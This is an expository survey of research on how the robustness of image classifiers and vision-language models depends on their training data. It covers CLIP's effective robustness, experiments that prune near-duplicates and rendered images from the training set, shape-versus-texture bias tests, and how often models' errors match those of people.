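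The first possible explanation was the amount of data. Noisy Student, which trained on 300 million pictures, reached 82.9% accuracy on the altered images, higher than CLIP, but its errors were much less like people's. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the amount of data presumably does not explain what is special about CLIP. This is weak evidence, because the two models also differ in architecture, loss and labels, and Noisy Student learned from labels generated by another model.

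About 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, and CLIP might have benefited from avoiding them. To test this, researchers used CLIP to relabel all 1.3 million training images and trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on the new labels. They did this once with CLIP's top choice for each image and once with its full list of class probabilities. Neither version produced a strong improvement on any of their measures.

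The third candidate was the image-text loss. OpenAI had released a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 in place of the vision transformer. This version did poorly on nearly all the altered images, so the loss is not enough by itself to produce CLIP's results. Geirhos and colleagues attribute those results to an interaction between CLIP's loss and its architecture.

This can be consistent with a result that Fang and colleagues cite from OpenAI, that architecture and size do not affect the robustness of CLIP models, because the studies measured different things. OpenAI and Fang's group corrected for ImageNet accuracy and used natural shifts, whereas Geirhos and colleagues compared raw accuracy on images, most of which were distorted by a program. A weaker CLIP model can have the same effective robustness as a stronger one and still get many more distorted images wrong.

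### Number of pictures against number of classes

Miller and colleagues had found that pretraining on ImageNet moved models off the usual line for iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (NeurIPS 2023), Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues used this effect to study pretraining data. They pretrained networks on altered versions of ImageNet and other datasets, fine-tuned them all on the same 129,000 wildlife pictures, and tested them on familiar and unfamiliar cameras. They scored the networks by macro F1, which gives rare species as much weight as common ones.

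The number of pretraining images mattered most. With 5,000 images, the fine-tuned models were about as robust as models without pretraining. With 25,000 they were clearly more robust, and robustness kept increasing with more images. The number of classes made no difference when the total number of images was fixed. With 60,000 images, four times as many classes gave the same robustness as four times as many images per class, and the same was true with 300,000. The choice of classes didn't matter either. Networks pretrained only on inanimate objects were as robust on wildlife as networks pretrained only on animals.

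The type of pretraining image still had some effect. Pretraining on computer-generated fractals helped much less than pretraining on natural images, even with ten times as many fractals. Images generated by Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, worked as well as real ones with 150,000 images and slightly worse with a million.

This result differs from that of Fang and colleagues because the two experiments vary different datasets. The subsets that Fang and colleagues cite are smaller samples of the same distribution used to measure ordinary accuracy. In this experiment, the pretraining pictures are a second source of data besides the wildlife photographs, and a larger second source gives the network more to transfer.

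The benefit of more pretraining data also levels off. Ramanujan and colleagues took CLIP models pretrained on 15 million to 400 million images and fine-tuned them on iWildCam. All of them fell on the same line as models pretrained on ImageNet, so even hundreds of times more data brought no further effective robustness. Fine-tuning may be partly responsible, since it also reduced effective robustness on ImageNet's shifted test sets. The finding is also limited in scope, because pretraining did not increase effective robustness on satellite images and the team could not explain why iWildCam differs.

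### Removing pictures that resemble the test

If the kind of picture matters so much, CLIP may score well on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R because its training data contains drawings, possibly including the test pictures.

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) gives good reason to suspect that CLIP's accuracy depends partly on how closely test images resemble its training images. About 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch had a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, an open collection of 400 million image–text pairs, while only 0.04% had one in ImageNet's own training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches that had duplicates, but only 35% of those with no close match.

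The team then made the web collection as unlike the test sets as ImageNet is. They had already removed duplicates from the collection, which left about 200 million pairs, and added ImageNet's training pictures. They used a trained CLIP network to turn every picture into a list of numbers, and measured the similarity of two pictures as the cosine of the angle between their lists. For each test picture, they found its similarity to the closest picture in ImageNet's training set, say 0.6, and deleted every web picture whose similarity to that test picture was higher. They then trained CLIP from scratch on what remained.

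For each test set, the training pictures that were closer to the test pictures than ImageNet's own training pictures were deleted. This removed 8.3 million pictures for ImageNet-Sketch, and accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. For ImageNet-R, it removed 5.7 million, and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. For ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, it removed fewer than 300,000 each, and accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point.

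CLIP kept most of its advantage on sketches after the deletions. The trend line for ImageNet-trained models predicts about 14% accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch for a model as accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures as the CLIP trained on the reduced data. Before the deletions, CLIP scored about 36 points above that prediction, and close matches accounted for only about 5 of those points.

But the procedure left many drawings in the training data. It deleted a sketch of a lighthouse that looked like a test sketch, and kept sketches of other things. A model could learn from those sketches how drawings differ from photographs, and combine this with what it learned from photographs of lighthouses to recognize a lighthouse sketch. The team raised this possibility but did not resolve it.

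### Removing a whole style

A year later, a partly overlapping team tested the stronger version of the objection in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They set out to remove every drawing, painting and other rendition from the training data, whether or not it resembled a test picture. They labelled 19,000 random web pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, based on texture. Pictures with fine surface detail counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified surfaces counted as renditions. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of these labels and ran them over the 200 million pairs with a strict threshold, which gave 57 million pictures that were almost certainly photographs or photograph-like and 16 million that were almost certainly renditions. They discarded the rest.

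The classifiers also showed that the 2023 pruning had changed the share of renditions only slightly. Renditions made up at least 6.4% of the pruned training set, compared with at least 7.9% of the full collection.

The team then trained CLIP on datasets of equal size but different contents. The table gives average accuracy (%) on five test sets of photographs and seven of renditions.

| Training set (57 million pairs) | Photographs | Renditions |
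|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.9 | 22.0 |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.6 | 40.7 |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on them was nearly halved, while accuracy on photographs hardly changed. The test sets also needed cleaning, since 141 of the 1,000 ImageNet-R pictures that the team labelled by hand were natural or ambiguous. On the cleaned test sets, the photographs-only model scored 17.8% on renditions and the model trained on the random sample scored 39.6%. The accuracy ratio between the two kinds of model stayed roughly constant from 4 million to 57 million training pictures, so adding more photographs did not close the gap. The team expects the same for larger sets but did not have enough pictures to check.

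Effective robustness showed the same split. On ObjectNet, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, the photographs-only model matched CLIP models trained on the mixed collection, but on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R it was far behind them.

Training on photographs did help somewhat with drawings. Models trained on larger sets of photographs needed far fewer added renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Still, adding a small number of renditions improved that accuracy more than adding a much larger number of photographs.

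### Generalisation and coverage

A larger training set might make a model more robust in two ways. It might teach the model to handle kinds of picture that the set does not contain (generalisation), or it might contain more kinds of picture (coverage). The 2024 experiment supports coverage as the main explanation for CLIP's scores on renditions, with a smaller contribution from generalisation.

The case is less clear for ObjectNet and the other sets of photographs. CLIP's advantage there does not depend on having seen drawings, but the photographs-only training set presumably includes photographs of chairs seen from above and kettles on bedroom floors, and these experiments did not remove them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues noted in 2023 that removing such pictures would be difficult because it is hard to say which ones are of the same kind as those in ImageNet-A. *LAION-C* argues that the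 same objection applies to the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

Coverage still counts as a gain in average-case robustness, which depends only on how often a model is right on the pictures it meets. Suppose a fraction $w$ of those pictures are photographs and the rest are renditions. The overall risk is then

$$R(f) = w\,R_{\text{photo}}(f) + (1-w)\,R_{\text{rendition}}(f)$$

and anything that lowers either term lowers the total. With $w=\tfrac12$, the accuracies in the table give an error rate of 70.6% for the photographs-only model and 60.9% for the one trained on the random sample. Someone who uses the model to sort a mixed collection of pictures benefits from the difference whatever its cause.

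The cause of a model's robustness matters for predicting how it will handle a new shift. If a model recognizes cartoons because it was trained on cartoons, its ImageNet-R score is weak evidence of how well it will recognize thermal images or other kinds of pictures that are rare on the web. Broader training data also gives limited protection against adversarial attacks. Unlike a cartoon, an adversarial perturbation depends on the parameters of the model under attack, so data collected from the web before training can't include examples of it, except for perturbations made for other models that happen to fool this one too.

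### Pose, size and background

If robustness depends on how much variation the training data covers, gaps should remain wherever web pictures are too uniform. Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) looked for such gaps under controlled conditions in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*. They placed 3D models of objects from 54 classes in front of varied backgrounds to produce more than 7 million images. For each of five factors (pose, size, position, background and lighting colour), they picked one usual value, such as an upright pose. They fine-tuned eleven pretrained networks on objects shown at the usual values, then tested them on new objects while changing one factor at a time.

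After fine-tuning, the networks classified on average 82.7% of new objects correctly at the usual values. Changing the pose lowered this by 50 points, the background by 22, the size by 20, the position by 6 and the lighting colour by 3. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the last two did little harm because simple edits to a training picture, such as shifting it or altering its colours, imitate them well. Such edits cannot show an object from behind. In earlier experiments by Djolonga and colleagues, more pretraining data helped with rotation, possibly because their flat cut-out objects could turn only within the picture, which simple edits can imitate.

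More pretraining data narrowed the gaps somewhat. The comparison covered four kinds of network, with versions pretrained on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures and versions pretrained on 14 million from the full collection. With more data, the average loss across the five factors fell from 20.3 to 17.6 points with fine-tuning, and from 22.3 to 19.5 when only a new final layer was trained. In two of the eight comparisons, the loss was slightly larger with more data.

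CLIP, trained on 400 million pictures, did no better than the networks trained on 14 million. When only a final layer was trained, a change of pose lowered accuracy by 42.4 points for CLIP and 42.3 for an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. CLIP had comparable gaps when tested zero-shot, and so did a CLIP model trained on 2 billion pictures. These figures are raw drops in accuracy, not measurements of effective robustness. They also come from rendered objects and models more than four years old, so they don't establish how current models would do.

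Ibrahim and colleagues also measured how much variety the further training needs. Even when half of each object's pictures varied, large gaps remained for pose and size. When only some classes varied, the other classes benefited only if they were very similar to those. If pretraining on web data works the same way, pictures of chairs from every angle will do little to help a model recognize lighthouses from unusual angles, since people nearly always photograph lighthouses upright from the ground. A dataset would then need to cover combinations of object and viewpoint, which grow in number much faster than objects or viewpoints alone.

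### What data and parameters each contribute

The best-supported finding about data is that effective robustness depends on which pictures a model trains on. Fang et al. and Mayilvahanan et al. changed the pictures while keeping the other main conditions nearly fixed, and effective robustness changed too. Adding more pictures of the same kind mostly raises accuracy along the existing line. The main exception is pretraining for a different task, where Ramanujan et al. found that more pictures raised effective robustness, at least up to about a million.

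Experiments that vary only the number of parameters are scarcer, but the results of Geirhos and colleagues allow a rough comparison. They tested six ResNets trained on the same 14 million images. The smallest, with 50 layers, averaged 65.4% on the altered images, and one with 152 layers and four times the width averaged 68.8%. The best of the six scored 69.4%, so much larger networks gained at most about 4 points when the amount of data was fixed. Increasing the data for a fixed network produced a larger gain. A ResNet-50 trained on 940 million images scored 67.7%, about 12 points more than the standard ResNet-50 trained on 1.3 million. The two training procedures also differed, so some of the 12 points may not be due to the data.

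The team also fitted a statistical model to all 52 networks, and its results support the same conclusion. Training on more than the standard ImageNet set strongly predicted accuracy on the altered images, while using a transformer instead of a convolutional network had no significant effect by itself. The statistical model did not include the number of parameters, and it put training sets of 14 million and 940 million images in the same "large" category.

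Model size and data also interact, as in the 2020 experiments of Djolonga and colleagues, so strictly separating their effects is somewhat artificial. A large network trained without varied data stays on the ImageNet line, while a small one trained with varied data can rise above it but still make many mistakes.

Captions, cleaner labels and the choice of prompt contribute little to robustness on their own. In the models tested, neither more data nor more parameters has yet eliminated the accuracy lost on objects in unusual poses. Experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that training on many objects seen from many angles reduces this loss more than simply adding images.

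## Tests that set shape against texture

A line drawing of a cat keeps its outline but loses its fur, so a classifier that recognises cats by their fur will probably fail on the drawing, while one that goes by outline may succeed. This could partly explain why models trained only on photographs do badly on renditions. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs), such as ResNet-50, rely on shape or texture. The team first tried silhouettes and edge drawings, on which the networks did much worse than people. But the networks had been trained on photographs, so they might have failed because the pictures were unfamiliar. The team therefore made pictures that look more like photographs but combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

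### The cue-conflict test

The team collected 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday classes such as bear, bottle, cat, clock, elephant and truck, and 48 texture images, three per class. For an animal, the texture was a close-up of its skin or fur. For a manufactured object, it was usually many of them together, such as bottles side by side. The team kept only images that four ImageNet-trained networks all classified correctly.

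They then blended pairs of images by style transfer, which uses a trained network to describe an image in two ways. The content description records how strongly the network's internal filters respond at each position. The style description records which filters tend to respond together anywhere in the image, so it keeps the look of a surface but loses the layout. Given a photograph of a cat and a close-up of elephant skin, style transfer adjusts the pixels of a new image until its content matches the cat and its style matches the skin. The result is a cat with elephant skin. A standard ResNet-50 gave one such image a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant, and no cat was among its three most likely answers.

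The team made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape class with a texture class, 1,280 in all. They left 80 of these out of the score because the shape and texture came from the same class and so did not conflict.

ImageNet's 1,000 classes are narrower than the 16 in the test, so the team used the WordNet hierarchy to map a network's answers to the broader classes. "Tabby cat", for example, counts as "cat". Ten people took the same test. They saw each picture for a fraction of a second, followed by a noise pattern that limited further visual processing, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture.

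If $N_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of pictures that an observer assigns to the shape class and $N_{\text{texture}}$ the number assigned to the texture class, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, such as "oven" for the elephant-skinned cat, are not counted. An observer who gives the shape class for 300 of the 1,200 pictures, the texture class for 500 and something else for 400 has a shape bias of 300 out of 800, or 37.5%.

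People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet, the oldest of the four networks. A much deeper ResNet-152 was also biased towards texture, as was a ResNet-101 trained on a different image dataset.

Geirhos and colleagues traced this preference to the training data. A modified ResNet-50 that can only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's shape, still reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet's validation pictures, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary network. A network can therefore do fairly well on ImageNet without learning shapes. To make texture an unreliable cue, they repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. On the repainted pictures, the 9-by-9 network reached only 10.0%. A ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81% with no more parameters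 or pictures than before, so a high shape bias does not require scale. The network's top-1 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.1% to 60.2%.

### Shape bias in larger models

Google's ViT-22B had the highest shape bias of any scaled-up classifier. Djolonga and colleagues fine-tuned it on ImageNet at three image sizes, and the version for 384 by 384 pixel images reached 87%. They put most vision models at 20 to 30%. A very large model can therefore come close to the human figure, but the cause is unclear because ViT-22B differs from those models in data, parameters and image size at once. On distorted images, the version fine-tuned at 224 pixels was the most accurate of the three.

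*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) offers a more systematic comparison. It covers ResNets and vision transformers of several sizes, pretrained on 1.3 million ImageNet pictures, 12.8 million pictures from the larger ImageNet collection, or 300 million JFT pictures, and then fine-tuned on the ImageNet competition set. For the cue-conflict pictures, it reports shape accuracy, the share of pictures that a model assigns to the shape class. Unlike the shape bias defined above, shape accuracy does not take texture answers into account, so the figures below cannot be compared with 22%, 87% or 96%. In the models' names, "x3" means three times the usual width, and the number after a slash, as in "/32", is the width of a transformer's patches in pixels.

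| Model | Parameters (millions) | Shape accuracy, 1.3m pictures (%) | Shape accuracy, 12.8m pictures (%) | Shape accuracy, 300m pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50x1 | 23 | 23.9 | 31.0 | 29.8 |
| ResNet-101x1 | 45 | 24.5 | 35.5 | 46.6 |
| ResNet-50x3 | 207 | 24.3 | 35.6 | 38.2 |
| ResNet-101x3 | 401 | 31.1 | 42.4 | 48.1 |
| ResNet-152x4 | 965 | 39.1 | 45.3 | 67.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | 86 | 40.3 | 48.5 | 59.0 |
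| ViT-B/16 | 86 | 38.3 | 46.6 | 50.3 |
| ViT-L/32 | 307 | 41.1 | 58.3 | 61.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | 307 | 23.3 | 48.3 | 53.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | 632 | – | 45.9 | 50.4 |

More pretraining data nearly always raised shape accuracy. Every model tested at both sizes improved when the dataset grew to 12.8 million images, and nine of the ten improved again when it grew to 300 million, the exception being the smallest ResNet. Model size had a much less regular effect. Among the JFT-trained ResNets, the network with 207 million parameters did worse than the one with 45 million. The largest transformer, ViT-H/14, scored about the same as ViT-B/16, which has a seventh as many parameters. Transformers with coarser patches had higher shape accuracy than those with finer patches in every pair, although in most pairs they were less accurate on ordinary images.

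Shape accuracy also does not closely track robustness. ViT-H/14 was the best of the JFT-trained models on ImageNet, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, but four of the other nine assigned clearly more cue-conflict pictures to the shape class. ViT-L/32 and ResNet-50x3 both had 55.4% accuracy on the renditions in ImageNet-R, but their shape accuracies were 61.9% and 38.2%.

### Models that answer in words

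Vision-language models combine an image network, often CLIP's, with a large language model, so a user can ask questions about a picture. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested such models on the cue-conflict pictures in two ways. In one, the model chose the best description from a lettered list of the 16 classes. In the other, it wrote a short caption, and a text-matching program found the closest class name.

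With the lettered list, shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. The models that could do both tasks averaged 61.6% with the list and 63.9% with captions. Both averages are well above ResNet-50's 22% and well below the human figure. CLIP ViT-L/14, the image network inside many of these models, scored about 60% zero-shot, so most of the rise over ResNet-50 was present before a language model was attached.

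To isolate what the language model adds, the team compared each of eleven models with its own image network. The differences in shape bias ranged from −9.5 to +7.4 points, and only four were statistically significant, two in each direction. The size of the language model had no consistent effect either. In LLaVA-NeXT, the difference fell from −0.2 points with a 7-billion-parameter language model to −3.9 with a 34-billion-parameter one. In LLaVA 1.5, it rose from +1.5 to +4.2 points as the language model grew from 7 to 13 billion parameters.

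The wording of the question made more difference. For one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, changing the prompt alone moved shape bias between 49% and 72%, with little effect on the share of pictures assigned to either the shape or the texture class. Gavrikov and colleagues found these prompts by using another language model to write them, score them on the cue-conflict pictures and revise them. Because the prompts were tuned on the test pictures, the range shows what is possible, not what an ordinary user would get. Hand-written requests to go by texture changed the answers more than requests to go by shape, which gave about the same results as neutral wording. People behave similarly, and still had a shape bias of about 70% when asked to go by texture.

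These models seem to use one cue and discard the other. In LLaVA-NeXT with a 7-billion-parameter language model, the shape and texture classes were the two most likely answers for only 17.7% of the pictures. The prompt results suggest that the image network passes on information about both cues, and that the language model does much of the selecting between them.

The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and current systems may score differently. GPT-4V, OpenAI's model at the time, refused to answer about one question in ten, so its scores rest on fewer answers than those of the other models, which refused fewer than one in a hundred.

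### What the score leaves out

Shape bias is a ratio, so it does not measure how often a model recognises either object in a picture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give an example in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. A model that assigns 8% of the pictures to the shape class and 2% to the texture class has a shape bias of 80%. A model with 80% and 20% has the same shape bias, although it recognises one of the two objects in every picture and the first model recognises neither in 90% of them.

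A model can therefore gain shape bias by getting worse at recognising textures. Kim and colleagues produced such a case by reducing the precision of the parameters in ImageNet-trained ResNets from 32 bits down to 2. As precision dropped, ImageNet accuracy fell and shape bias on the cue-conflict pictures rose. So to interpret a higher shape bias in a larger model, we also need to know its accuracy on each cue.

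The textures in these pictures are also hard to identify. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture in sampled pictures and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture. People in the 2018 experiments had recognised nearly all of the original texture images, so the blending seems to damage the texture cue. The human figure of 96% may therefore partly reflect textures that people could not identify, as well as a preference for shape. People asked to go by texture might have answered by shape for the same reason, so their figure of 70% does not settle the question.

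Limiting the answers to a few classes adds another distortion. If a model's first choice for a picture is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", but the list contains no rabbit, the test records "cat". Kim and colleagues measured this effect in ImageNet-trained convolutional networks. When the networks could give any label, they named the shape class for 4% of the cue-conflict pictures on average and the texture class for 21%. With the restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%. The shape bias calculated from these averages would be 16% with any label allowed and 40% with the restricted list.

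Their replacement test, REFINED-BIAS, shows the cues separately. It has 6,000 images in 20 classes, ten that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. Agreement between raters was 0.98 for the shape images and 0.80 for the texture images. A model ranks all its usual labels, and the score for each cue is the average of one divided by the rank of the correct label:

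$$S_{\text{shape}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_{\text{shape},i}} \qquad\qquad S_{\text{texture}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_{\text{texture},i}}$$

A correct label earns the reciprocal of its rank, so first place scores 1, second place ½ and hundredth place 0.01. Shape preference is $S_{\text{shape}}/(S_{\text{shape}}+S_{\text{texture}})$, and researchers can report the two sensitivities alongside it.

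On this test, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 has almost no texture preference. Its texture share is 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict pictures. Adversarial training raises the cue-conflict score but has no significant effect on the score for this test.

Kim and colleagues also tested two families of models pretrained at scale, after adding a final layer trained on ImageNet. The OpenCLIP models were trained on about 2 billion image–text pairs, and the DINOv2 models on 142 million images without captions. The cue-conflict pictures showed a statistically significant preference for shape in only one of three OpenCLIP models, while REFINED-BIAS showed one in all three. Both tests found a shape preference in every DINOv2 model. Within each family, models with higher ImageNet accuracy were more sensitive to both shape and texture. This suggests that larger models get better at using both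 cues rather than giving up texture for shape, but the evidence is limited because each family has so few models. The significance tests show that a preference exists, but not how strong it is or whether it grows with size.

REFINED-BIAS also has weaknesses. It measures how well a model recognises each cue alone, not which cue the model follows when the two conflict. Its balance between shape and texture depends on the choice of classes, since a harder set of textures would make every model look more shape-biased. The team validated it partly by checking that training methods meant to encourage the use of shape raised its score, which assumes those methods work as intended. The team's objections to the ratio and to the restricted labels hold even if the new test is flawed.

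### Does a higher shape bias make a model more robust?

Geirhos and colleagues proposed that people cope well with distorted pictures because they rely on shape, since noise, rain and snow disturb textures more than outlines. Laboratory tests of their ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures supported this. It beat the standard network on almost every distortion except blurring, although it had trained on none of them. On ImageNet-C, however, the same training did not help overall. The network's average corruption error (lower is better) was 77.3, compared with 76.7 for the standard network, despite a shape bias of 81%. It did better against noise but worse against most kinds of blur and against changes in brightness. A network trained on both repainted and ordinary pictures reached 69.3. The gain may therefore have come from more varied training pictures, with the higher shape bias as a side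 effect.

Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, tested the link between shape bias and robustness over a wider range of training methods. They trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes 39 times, altering the training images in a different way each time, including blur, rotation, simulated weather and brightness changes. They measured each network's shape bias and accuracy on the 17 sets of altered images from the 2021 study of 52 models. Networks with a higher shape bias were usually more accurate on the five sets with a changed style, such as sketches and silhouettes, and less accurate on the twelve sets with noise, blur and similar distortions. The team concluded that raising shape bias is not a reliable way to make a model more robust.

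Part of the link between shape bias and accuracy on the style sets is built in, because one of the five sets consists of the cue-conflict pictures themselves, on which an answer counts as correct if it matches the shape. The networks were all of one modest size, so the study cannot show whether shape bias and robustness rise together as models grow. It does show that they need not rise together when size stays fixed.

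Tripathi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *Robustifying Deep Vision Models Through Shape Sensitization*, reached the opposite conclusion with a different measure of shape. They found that, across models, robustness correlated closely with the fraction of a network's internal features that encode shape. They also laid the edges of one picture over another whose four quarters they had shuffled, and trained networks to name the object in the edges. This lowered a ResNet-50's ImageNet-C error from 75.0 to 58.5 and raised its ImageNet-A accuracy from 2.0% to 5.4%.

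Accuracy on the cue-conflict pictures alone would not have shown this improvement. A ResNet-50 trained with a rival method, which uses repainted pictures and their textures, scored 21.4% on them, the same as the edge-trained network, but its ImageNet-C error was 67.5, nine points worse than the edge-trained network's. Tripathi and colleagues object that the usual shape bias score ignores many of the test pictures and favours networks trained on repainted ones. Some of their disagreement with Golpayegani and colleagues may come from what each team counted as shape. Tripathi and colleagues attribute the gains to better encoding of shape, but their training also exposes networks to unusual pictures, which could help with distortions for other reasons.

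Their large unmodified vision transformer had higher cue-conflict accuracy than the small one (40.4% against 23.0%) and a lower ImageNet-C error (33.1 against 55.1), but it was also more accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures (85.8% against 74.6%). Comparisons across model sizes therefore cannot settle whether shape sensitivity causes robustness, because a model that improves at everything will look better on both.

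## Comparisons with people, image by image

Shape bias summarises what a model relies on across a whole set of pictures, but it doesn't show whether the model and a person fail on the same ones. If a person and a classifier each name 90 of 100 distorted photographs correctly, they may have missed the same ten or twenty different ones between them. If they missed the same ten, whatever makes a picture hard for the person probably makes it hard for the classifier too. Researchers who ask whether large models see more like people therefore compare answers one picture at a time.

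### Error consistency

Simply counting how often two observers agree does not work, because accurate observers agree mostly by both being right. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are unrelated, they will still both be right or both be wrong on a share of pictures equal to

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this with Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960 for agreement between raters. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures on which the observers actually agree, error consistency is

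$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Two observers who are each right 95% of the time would agree by chance on 90.5% of the pictures (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905). If they actually agree on 93%, their error consistency is (0.93 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.26. A value of 0 means that they agree as often as expected by chance, 1 means that they are right and wrong on exactly the same pictures, and a negative value means that they agree less often than expected by chance.

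Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) model a second observer who copies the first one's result, right or wrong, on some share of the pictures and answers the rest independently with the same accuracy. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, they prove that $\kappa$ then equals the copied share. A score of 0.26 therefore corresponds to copying about a quarter of the results.

Error consistency records only whether each answer is right. If a person calls a blurred cat a dog and a model calls it a truck, that counts as agreement.

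### How accuracy limits the score

Although the formula corrects for chance, accuracy still affects the result. Take a person who is right on 80% of the pictures and a model that is right on 95%. They must disagree on at least 15% of the pictures, so observed agreement cannot exceed 0.85. Expected agreement is 0.76 + 0.01 = 0.77. The highest possible error consistency is therefore 0.08 / 0.23, or about 0.35. The same calculation for other models compared with this person gives:

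| Model accuracy (%) | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 95 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible error consistency | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

As a model improves, its highest possible score rises until the model is as accurate as the person, and then falls. Suppose a model gets exactly the same 200 of 1,000 pictures wrong as the person, which gives a score of 1. If an improved version gets 150 of those 200 right and still makes no other errors, the score drops to 0.35, even though the person also gets the remaining 50 wrong. A model that gets all 1,000 right scores 0, whichever pictures the person gets wrong.

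So a model that is much more accurate than people has to look less like them on this measure. Klein and colleagues recommend choosing pictures that people get right about half of the time, because $\kappa$ then equals the copied share whatever the model's accuracy. This makes $\kappa$ easier to interpret but doesn't remove the limit. A model with 95% accuracy can copy at most a tenth of the results of a person who is right half of the time, since copying more would push its accuracy below 95%.

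### The 2021 laboratory comparison

The largest body of data on people comes from the 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues, which tested 52 models on 17 sets of altered images and recorded 85,120 answers from 90 people. Between four and ten people saw the same pictures from each set, so their individual errors can be compared. An earlier study had shown different pictures to different people, which allows a comparison only of average accuracy. As in the cue-conflict test, people saw each picture only briefly, here for a fifth of a second, and chose one of 16 classes.

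For each model, the team calculated error consistency with each person separately at each level of each distortion, and averaged the results. They left out the mildest level of each graded distortion because it barely changed the images. They also left out the levels at which people were right less than 20% of the time, because guesses have no meaningful pattern of errors.

The best models matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the 17 sets, and Noisy Student was well ahead overall. People might do better with a longer look, but the team kept the viewing time short because the models process a picture in a single pass.

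The results for errors were different. The table shows seven of the 52 models. "Same result as people" is the observed agreement, before correction for chance.

| Model | Training pictures | Accuracy (%) | Same result as people (%) | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 400 million | 70.8 | 75.8 | 0.281 |
| BiT ResNet-101x1 | 14 million | 67.2 | 73.3 | 0.252 |
| SWSL ResNeXt-101 | 940 million | 69.8 | 75.2 | 0.237 |
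| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9 | 66.5 | 0.208 |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3 | 74.4 | 0.206 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9 | 76.4 | 0.169 |
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 43.4 | 59.7 | 0.165 |

Noisy Student gave the same result as people more often than any other model, but almost entirely because it was so often right. After correction for chance, its errors were about as unlike people's as AlexNet's were, though AlexNet was half as accurate. CLIP had the highest error consistency of the 52 models. One adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a fairly high error consistency of 0.240 despite an accuracy of only 50.1%.

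People agreed with one another much more than any model agreed with them. Klein and colleagues put the gap in these data at roughly 0.2, which would put agreement among people between 0.4 and 0.5. A typical model, at about 0.2, would then reach around half the human level, and CLIP somewhat more.

### Where errors became more human, and where they did not

The average over 17 sets combines two different patterns. On five of the sets (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict pictures and blurred pictures), people were more accurate than the models. On these sets, higher accuracy almost perfectly predicted higher error consistency with people, and the models trained on the most data did best on both. On the sketches, the errors of CLIP and SWSL were about as similar to people's as to those of standard models. Geirhos and colleagues describe CLIP and SWSL as the first models to agree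 more with people than with standard models.

The models had become more accurate than people on the other twelve, which include changes of contrast and colour, rotation, added noise and pictures restyled as paintings. More accurate models were no more consistent with people than less accurate ones, and models still agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other.

The limit described above explains part of this split. Where people are more accurate than the model, improving the model brings its accuracy closer to theirs and raises the highest score it can reach. Where the model is already more accurate, improving it widens the gap and lowers that limit. Klein and colleagues plotted the accuracies behind every comparison in the 2021 data and found that many paired a model with a person of very different accuracy. Two people usually have similar accuracies, so the limit also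 explains some of their higher agreement with each other.

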